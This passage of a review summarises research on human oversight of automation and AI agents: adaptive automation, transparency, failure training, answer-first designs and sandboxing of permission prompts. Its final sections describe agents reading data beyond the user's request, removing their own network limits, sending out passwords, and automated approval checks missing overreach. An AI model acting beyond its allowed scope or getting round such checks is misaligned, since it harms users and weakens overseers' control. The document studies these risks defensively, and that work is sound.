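Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation. The standardised improvement was about 0.50 for workload, 0.35 for task performance and 0.30 for safety, which included situation awareness and recovery from failures. Gains were largest when the person's state triggered the changes in automation and smallest when performance did. These figures are encouraging but approximate. They combine comparisons with permanent automation and comparisons with manual work, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation rather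 than from adapting it. Only two of the studies tested how well people did the task by hand afterwards, with mixed results, so there is little evidence that adaptive automation preserves skills.

Each change in automation can also disrupt the person's work. Di Nocera and colleagues had students play Tetris with or without a projection of where the falling block would land. Both switching the projection on and switching it off disturbed the students. Reinerman-Jones and colleagues found that changes in automation harmed performance when people were already very busy, which is when an adaptive system is most likely to make such changes.

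Letting people decide when to change the level of automation avoids surprises but gives them another task. In a study by Kidwell and colleagues, people supervising several vehicles performed better and felt more confident when they chose the level themselves than when their performance triggered the changes. Their workload was also higher when they chose.

O'Hara and Higgins conclude that adaptive automation helped people recognise failures and recover from them, but call the research limited. Most of the experiments they describe measured how well people did their own tasks rather than how well they caught the automation's mistakes.

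### Helping the overloaded sense or skill

If people have several pools of mental resources, automation should help most when it relieves the one under the greatest strain. Taylor and colleagues tested this idea in a 2013 experiment described by O'Hara and Higgins. Sixty students each drove a simulated ground vehicle along a route while watching its video feed for enemies and a map for changes. Driving was fairly easy, but the other two tasks competed for the students' visual attention.

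The computer could sound an alert for 31 students whenever the map changed, without indicating what had changed, and could drive the vehicle for the other 29. The workload ratings in the table use NASA-TLX scales from 0 to 100.

| Average result | Sound alert | Driving aid |
|---|---|---|
| Map changes identified, help off | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Map changes identified, help on | 64.0% | 47.8% |
| Time pressure | 64.9 | 50.9 |
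| Effort | 74.0 | 61.6 |

The alert raised detection of map changes by about 20 percentage points, while the driving aid raised it by about 3. Neither had a significant effect on how many enemies students spotted. But students with the alert felt more time pressure and effort, and their heart rate variability also suggested a higher workload.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the alert made students aware of changes they would otherwise have missed, so they tried harder. Students with the driving aid may have disengaged. A designer who looked only at workload would have picked the driving aid, although it hardly improved performance. Every session included some help, so the experiment can't establish whether the alert raised workload or the driving aid lowered it.

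In half of the sessions, the help was meant to adapt to demand, turning on three minutes after the work got harder and off three minutes after it got easier. But demand changed so often that the help was on for half of the busy time and half of the quiet time. Students with the alert identified 50.3% of map changes in these sessions, compared with 59.7% when it was always available. This is weak evidence against adaptive automation, because the help wasn't concentrated in the periods when students needed it.

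The alert sounded for every change, so the experiment also didn't test what happens when an alert fails. Students who had learned to wait for the sound might have missed a silent change they would otherwise have seen.

### Showing what the automation is doing

Another method is to display what the automation is doing, what it is responsible for and how it affects the system. Researchers call this *transparency*. It should save operators from working out the automation's behaviour from its effects, and make wrong behaviour easier to notice.

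Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, tested transparency in three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear simulator. Transparency improved the operators' performance in the first two experiments, which concerned automation of individual plant components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The benefits did not appear in the third, where the automation carried out procedures by itself and separate displays represented its activity.

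An AI agent that carries out a series of steps is more like the automation in the third experiment than that in the first two, and Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about applying the principle to such systems. One possible reason is that an operator can compare the state of a valve with what it should be, whereas judging a procedure means following many steps and the reasons for them. But the third experiment also used a different kind of display, which could explain the result.

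The approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues gave more support for transparency with AI agents. Fuller prompts led people to approve fewer unsafe requests, but also raised their workload.

### Training with deliberate failures

People who have only seen a system succeed may not know what its failures look like. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some of the 24 participants in a process-control simulation to rare failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than the others did. People who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked least. The training should therefore reduce such errors, though the researchers warned that it might not remove the risk completely.

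The kind of failure people practise with also matters. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey gave 24 people an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid missed, while the rest were only told that it might fail. The first group relied less blindly on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but did not check the diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors.

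A hospital that trained its pharmacists only with missing alerts might therefore make them better at noticing dangerous drug combinations but no better at rejecting a wrong dose. To prepare them for both, the training would have to include wrong doses too.

The 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, is more pessimistic and concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That seems too strong if it means that training has no effect, because students in Manzey and colleagues' later experiment who had seen an early failure were less likely to accept the final wrong diagnosis. The evidence does support the weaker reading that some people will still make these errors after training.

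Failure training is unlikely to lower workload, because it works by getting people to check more. It is also unclear how often people would need to repeat it, because experiments have produced conflicting results on how long people stay careful after a failure.

### Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's

A person who sees the AI's answer first may never consider any other. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared designs that showed the AI's answer and explanation immediately with three designs meant to make people think for themselves. In these three, people had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

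The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement for it. The simulated AI recognised the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient and two ratings of the experience.

| Average result | No AI | Immediate answer | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
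| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the task difficult (1–5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| Found the system complex (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

When the AI was wrong, the share of correct answers more than tripled with the designs that made people think first. But people without AI still did much better on those pictures, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, when the AI was correct, people got about 72% right if they saw its answer immediately and about 67% if they had to think first. They had apparently become more willing to reject good advice as well as bad.

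The results for the three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer is better than waiting or clicking a button.

The added effort and lower satisfaction are also less clear than the paper's summary suggests. People rated the systems that made them think as more complex, but rated the task as no more difficult, and the differences in trust and preference were not significant. The evidence for a trade-off is mainly that people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less. This is a correlation, and they might have disliked the system either because it made them think or because they had noticed its mistakes.

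Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more, but this depended on the measure. When the AI was wrong, only they became significantly better at choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement. Both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the ingredient alone (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%).

Wrong advice from an AI can still mislead people who commit to their own answer before seeing it. In the radiography study, everyone answered first, and wrong output still lowered their accuracy. The quiz players also answered first, but they used the agents' answers well. Neither study compared this order with showing people the AI's answer immediately.

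The method is also hard to apply when producing the answer is most of the work, as with the clerk's insurance reports. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) treats how to adapt such designs to AI-written text as an open question. One possibility is to commit only to a condition the result must meet. For example, a programmer could write down that a charge and an equal refund should add up to zero before looking at the agent's code.

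### Fewer approval requests

An agent doesn't need to ask permission for every step if it can do little damage. A sandbox limits which files the agent can change and which servers it can contact. The agent works freely within those limits and asks only before going beyond them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code.

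The two limits depend on each other. An agent with free access to the internet could send out any passwords it can read, and an agent that can change any file could alter the system and remove its own network restrictions. Even with both limits, an agent in Claude Code's sandbox can change files in the project it is working on, so it could still delete them.

The 84% figure measures the drop in prompts, not how much total workload fell or whether people checked the remaining 16% more carefully. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, including two dangerous ones that both go beyond the sandbox's limits. The user now sees 32 prompts, and the share that are dangerous rises from 1% to about 6%. If the user reads the prompts more carefully as a result, they will catch more of the dangerous requests, but they will still miss both if they approve everything. Anthropic published no test of which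 happens.

In the closest test, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help plan a trip. One group reviewed every action. For another, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The third group chose in advance whether to allow, forbid or be asked about each of four kinds of action.

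| Average result | Approve every action | AI model filters | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Actions beyond the request that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

Filtering removed 44% of the prompts, but people did not refuse more of the actions they should have questioned. They spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8, though the filter had removed some of the easiest ones. People with their own rules mostly had the agent ask for approval, then approved two thirds of the excessive actions it asked about. Their rules appeared to save time compared with approving every action, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm a reduction.

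These results don't rule out a benefit from fewer prompts in real use. Eighteen prompts in a short session may not tire anyone, whereas Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more. Yan also recruited some participants in the rules group later, without random assignment, so that group's poor result is less certain.

Another option is to let software make most of the approval decisions. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety system had flagged and found that 2.4% of those with automated approval involved serious harm the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. Users chose the approval mode themselves, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic advised against using it to replace careful human review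 of high-stakes systems.

Limits can also loosen over time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that 16 of 21 agent products let users restrict where the agent can act. According to the paper, each click on "always allow" widens the limits, and nothing narrows them again. Users then see fewer prompts because the agent has more freedom, even though its actions are no safer.

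### Effects on workload and error detection

"Untested" in the table means that these experiments give no result for that effect.

| Method | Workload | Catching errors |
|---|---|---|
| Person chooses the action | Higher than with recommended decisions in the submarine task | People still accept wrong diagnoses; results for wrong recommendations conflict |
| Adaptive automation | Usually lower, but switching can disrupt busy people | Limited evidence of a benefit |
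| Help for the overloaded sense | Higher with the sound alert than with the driving aid | More map changes noticed; untested when the alert fails |
| Transparency | Higher with fuller approval prompts | Fewer unsafe approvals; no benefit found for nuclear procedure automation |
| Failure training | Untested | Fewer omission errors after practice with missed faults; no fewer commission errors |
| Thinking before seeing the AI's answer | Task no harder, system more complex | Better than with an immediate answer, worse than without AI |
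| Sandbox | 84% fewer prompts; total workload untested | Untested for the remaining prompts |
| AI model filters the prompts | 44% fewer prompts | No improvement on the remaining prompts |
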